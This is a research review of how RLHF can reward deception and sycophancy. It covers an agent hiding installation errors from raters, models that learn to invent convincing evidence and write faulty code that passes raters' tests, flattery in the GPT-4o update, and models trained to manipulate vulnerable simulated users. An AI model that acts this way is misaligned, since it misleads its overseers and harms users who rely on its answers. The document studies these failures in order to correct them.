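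### Raters who see only part of what happened

One cause of shared bias is missing information. A software agent may run hundreds of commands while the rater reads only a log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) models a rater who sees an observation o instead of the full sequence of events s. The rater's belief B(s | o) gives a probability to each sequence that could have produced the observation, and the rater compares outputs by their expected reward under that belief.

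Standard RLHF ignores this step and treats the ratings as judgements of the events themselves. If each sequence of events always produces the same observation, RLHF with unlimited data learns the apparent reward

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) · G(s′)

where G is the true total reward, o(s) is what the rater sees when s happens, and the sum covers every sequence s′. Training then finds the policy whose results look best to the rater.

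Lang and colleagues define two ways for such a policy to go wrong, both relative to a truly optimal policy. In deceptive inflation, the rater overestimates the policy more on average, and the policy looks better than the optimal one. In overjustification, the rater underestimates the policy less on average, but the policy earns less true reward because some of its effort goes into making a good impression. They prove that if none of the policies that look best to the rater is truly optimal, RLHF must produce at least one of these failures. The proof does not assume that the model intends to deceive.

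In their example of deceptive inflation, an agent installs software and can suppress error messages. For illustration, suppose half of all attempts succeed. Success is worth 6, a failure with a visible error is worth −5, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −6. Installing openly is then worth 0.5 on average, while hiding errors is worth 0. A hidden failure leaves an empty log, but so does skipping the installation, which is worth 0. If the rater thinks that only 10% of empty logs conceal a failure, an empty log looks worth −0.6, and hiding errors appears to be worth 2.7 on average. Hiding errors looks worse than installing openly only if the rater thinks that more than 83% of empty logs conceal a failure.

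Suspicion can cause the opposite failure. Another installer prints nothing when it succeeds, unless the agent requests a long log that the rater dislikes reading. Suppose that a quiet success is worth 6, a success with the long log 4, a visible failure −1 and skipping the installation 0. If half of attempts succeed, installing quietly is the best policy, with an average value of 2.5. The rater cannot distinguish a quiet success from a skipped installation, so both look worth 6p, where p is the rater's belief that silence means success. Skipping looks best when p is above 25%, because it never produces an error message, and installing with the long log looks best when p is lower. With these numbers, training therefore doesn't lead to the best policy at any value of p.

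#### When the true reward can be recovered

A developer who knows the rater's beliefs can sometimes infer the true reward from the ratings. But two reward functions produce identical ratings if the difference between their total rewards has the same average, under the rater's beliefs, for every observation. Lang and colleagues prove that the ratings determine the true total reward, up to a constant, exactly when adding up rewards for individual states cannot produce any such difference except a constant one.

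The ratings contain enough information in the quiet installer example but not in the hidden errors example, where a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. The ratings determine only the rater's average over those two cases, so a reward function that strongly favours suppression fits the ratings equally well.

Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four simulated versions of these examples. Standard RLHF learned the wrong policy in all four, while accounting for the rater's beliefs produced the best policy in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the ratings had left the reward ambiguous. They also prove that when the ratings do determine the reward, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred reward. The correction is hard to apply in practice because developers do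 not have a probability model of what each rater believes, and people do not form beliefs about every detail of a complex system.

### Raters with too little time

Raters can also have the information and lack the time to use it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks with known answers:

- **Reading comprehension.** The model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had the passage and three minutes to judge each answer.
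- **Programming.** The model wrote a Python program. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests.

The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. For reading, they used one reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments and another trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on pairs of chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly wrote a few simple tests. Raters then judged outputs for 250 questions per task, without knowing whether each came from the model before or after training.

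| Task and reward | Change in approval | Rating errors | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The raters had not become careless; on programming tasks, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test a rater wrote. One such program passed only 27% of the full set of tests, compared with 58% for the untrained model's attempt, whose mistake was easier to spot.

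In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead. Correctness rose, and raters accepted far fewer wrong outputs than after training on the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the imperfect rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

#### A challenge to the reading results

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models were never given the passages, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but had no way to check it. The policy was given passages cut to a few hundred tokens, and by GPT-4o's estimate 86–88% of these did not contain enough information to answer the question. Without that information, the policy can improve its score only by becoming more persuasive.

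In a rerun of the experiment with the general reward model, both models received the full passages, Llama 3.1 replaced Llama 2, and the policy reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When the passages were cut again but the other changes were kept, accuracy stayed close to chance.

In a response printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original researchers said that truncation is common in popular training software and that withholding the passage imitates raters who have no time to read it. That is true of some real situations, but their own paper presented the set-up as ordinary RLHF, and a competent developer would normally give the model the text it has to answer questions about.

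The challenge does not overturn all of the evidence. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human ratings, so nobody knows whether people would accept more of the corrected model's remaining errors. They also did not rerun the programming task. About a third of its prompts were cut, but they would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect. The reading results therefore show what happens when the reward does not depend on the truth at all, and the programming results are better evidence about raters who can check only some of the truth.

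### Do raters prefer flattery?

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to agree with the user when it should not. To find its cause, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. A language model described each pair of responses using 23 features, such as which was more truthful, and a regression estimated how much each feature affected which response people chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of people's choices, though raters also rewarded truthfulness. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability of a response being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

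The same researchers then wrote responses to 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used for Anthropic's Claude 2 scored a persuasive response endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the false response, but on the hardest misconceptions the false response still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The test was severe because the researchers had selected each false response as the most convincing of 4,096.

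Optimising against that reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-n sampling reduced two of the three forms measured, while reinforcement learning increased two. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so ratings cannot be the only cause.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) add that agreement is often the right response. They used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each response agreed with it. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred response agreed more than the other, minus the share in which it agreed less.

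| Dataset | Overall gap | Gap for invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's comparisons | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Ties were the most common result in all three. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, while Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to study differences in values. These results count against the idea that raters everywhere like flattery, and suggest that the bias depends heavily on who the raters are and what they are asked to judge.

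#### How training enlarges a small preference

A weak preference for agreement can still have a large effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, assume a reward model fitted to unlimited data, which removes every error except the raters' own. If the base model agrees with a false belief with probability p, the tilted policy changes that probability by

p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀)/Z

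Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's agreeing responses, m₀ is the same average over its corrections, and Z is the normalising constant. Agreement rises whenever m₁ is larger than m₀.

Suppose the base model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and raters choose the agreeing response over the correction in 55% of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the agreeing response's reward is then only 0.2 higher. If all agreeing responses score alike and all corrections score alike, tilting at β = 0.2 raises agreement to 40%, and tilting at β = 0.05 raises it to 93%.

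Under weak optimisation, whether training increases or reduces agreement depends on the average log-odds that raters choose it. Counting wins is not enough to predict this. If agreement wins 60% of the time on nine pairs out of ten but only 1% of the time on the tenth, the average is slightly negative, and training reduces agreement.

Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction on factual questions in which the user suggests or defends a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing responses and 64 corrections and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As predicted, best-of-n made the model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others.

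### Training on users' reactions

Users' reactions are cheaper than paid ratings and come from the people the model is meant to serve, but they mostly reflect how a reply felt at the time. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model at Meta to predict which chatbot messages users would mark with a heart. In live tests of ten model versions, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts.

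They then trained a 70-billion-parameter model on this reward together with rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, hearts rose by 9.7% with a small weight on the new reward and by 28% with a larger one. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight. The model became more effusive, and over-optimisation led it to close conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". The reward model had predicted hearts well, but hearts are a poor measure of how much a response helps.

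Harm can also be concentrated among so few users that it barely changes an average over all of them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

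#### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI completed an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes that had looked beneficial individually: an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of memory, and fresher data. The company believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

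OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part". It said that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, and that memory can worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory does so broadly. Its account includes no experiment that removes one change at a time. In an earlier statement, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, it had simply blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback". The episode is therefore good evidence that a deployed model can become sycophantic after a change in its rewards, but weak evidence about how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed.

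The testing failure is better documented. Automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the model because of the positive signals from users. Those signals had the same weakness as the new reward, since both depended on whether people liked the replies.

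### Improving the ratings

Giving raters more time helps when the answer can be found. The correct answers in the reading task came from groups of three to five people without a time limit, so the time-limited raters were making avoidable mistakes. Tools are less certain to help, since raters in the programming task could run the code and still accepted many more faulty programs after the model was trained. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many cheap ratings with a smaller number of expensive ones made with full information.

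AI assistance can help raters spend their limited time on likely mistakes. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that critiques written by a model helped people find about 50% more flaws in summaries. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had two models argue for opposing answers to reading comprehension questions. Human judges who could not read the passage reached 88% accuracy with the debate, against 60% without it. Parrish and colleagues had earlier found that two-turn debates did not help people with hard reading questions, so the format seems to matter. These experiments measured the accuracy of judgements but did not train a policy against the assisted ratings. Such training would reward the policy for finding arguments that mislead raters despite the assistance.

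Another remedy is to delay the rating until the consequences are visible. *RLHS* (2025) shows raters a simulation of what happens after the user follows the model's advice. In three simulated advice tasks and in experiments with people, training on these delayed ratings produced advice that served users significantly better than training on immediate feedback did, and users remained highly satisfied. The method depends on an accurate simulation, and the researchers warn that a simple one may miss effects that unfold over several stages.

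If the bias is known, a developer can subtract it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs, a penalty of β · log(m₁/m₀) on agreeing responses. In the example above, the penalty is 0.2, equal to the raters' bias, and it returns agreement to 20%. They did not test the correction, but they cite a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy with a similar penalty. The correction requires a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs, and a policy could learn to exploit that detector too.

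### Evidence that RLHF improves models

Despite these failures, training on ratings can improve models. The best-known evidence comes from InstructGPT. OpenAI's evaluators preferred the outputs of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 at the same size about 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of the task. They also preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the full-sized GPT-3.

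OpenAI repeated the comparison with raters who had supplied none of the training data, and these raters preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The model had therefore learned more than the tastes of the people who trained it. Part of the improvement over GPT-3 came from the labellers' demonstrations, but models that also had reward training beat models trained on demonstrations alone. Because the new raters were still people judging text under similar conditions, this check could not reveal a bias that most people share.

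Tasks with known answers can reveal whether human ratings reward the wrong outputs. In the corrected reading experiment by Chandna and colleagues, training to satisfy ordinary human preferences raised accuracy by 23 percentage points.
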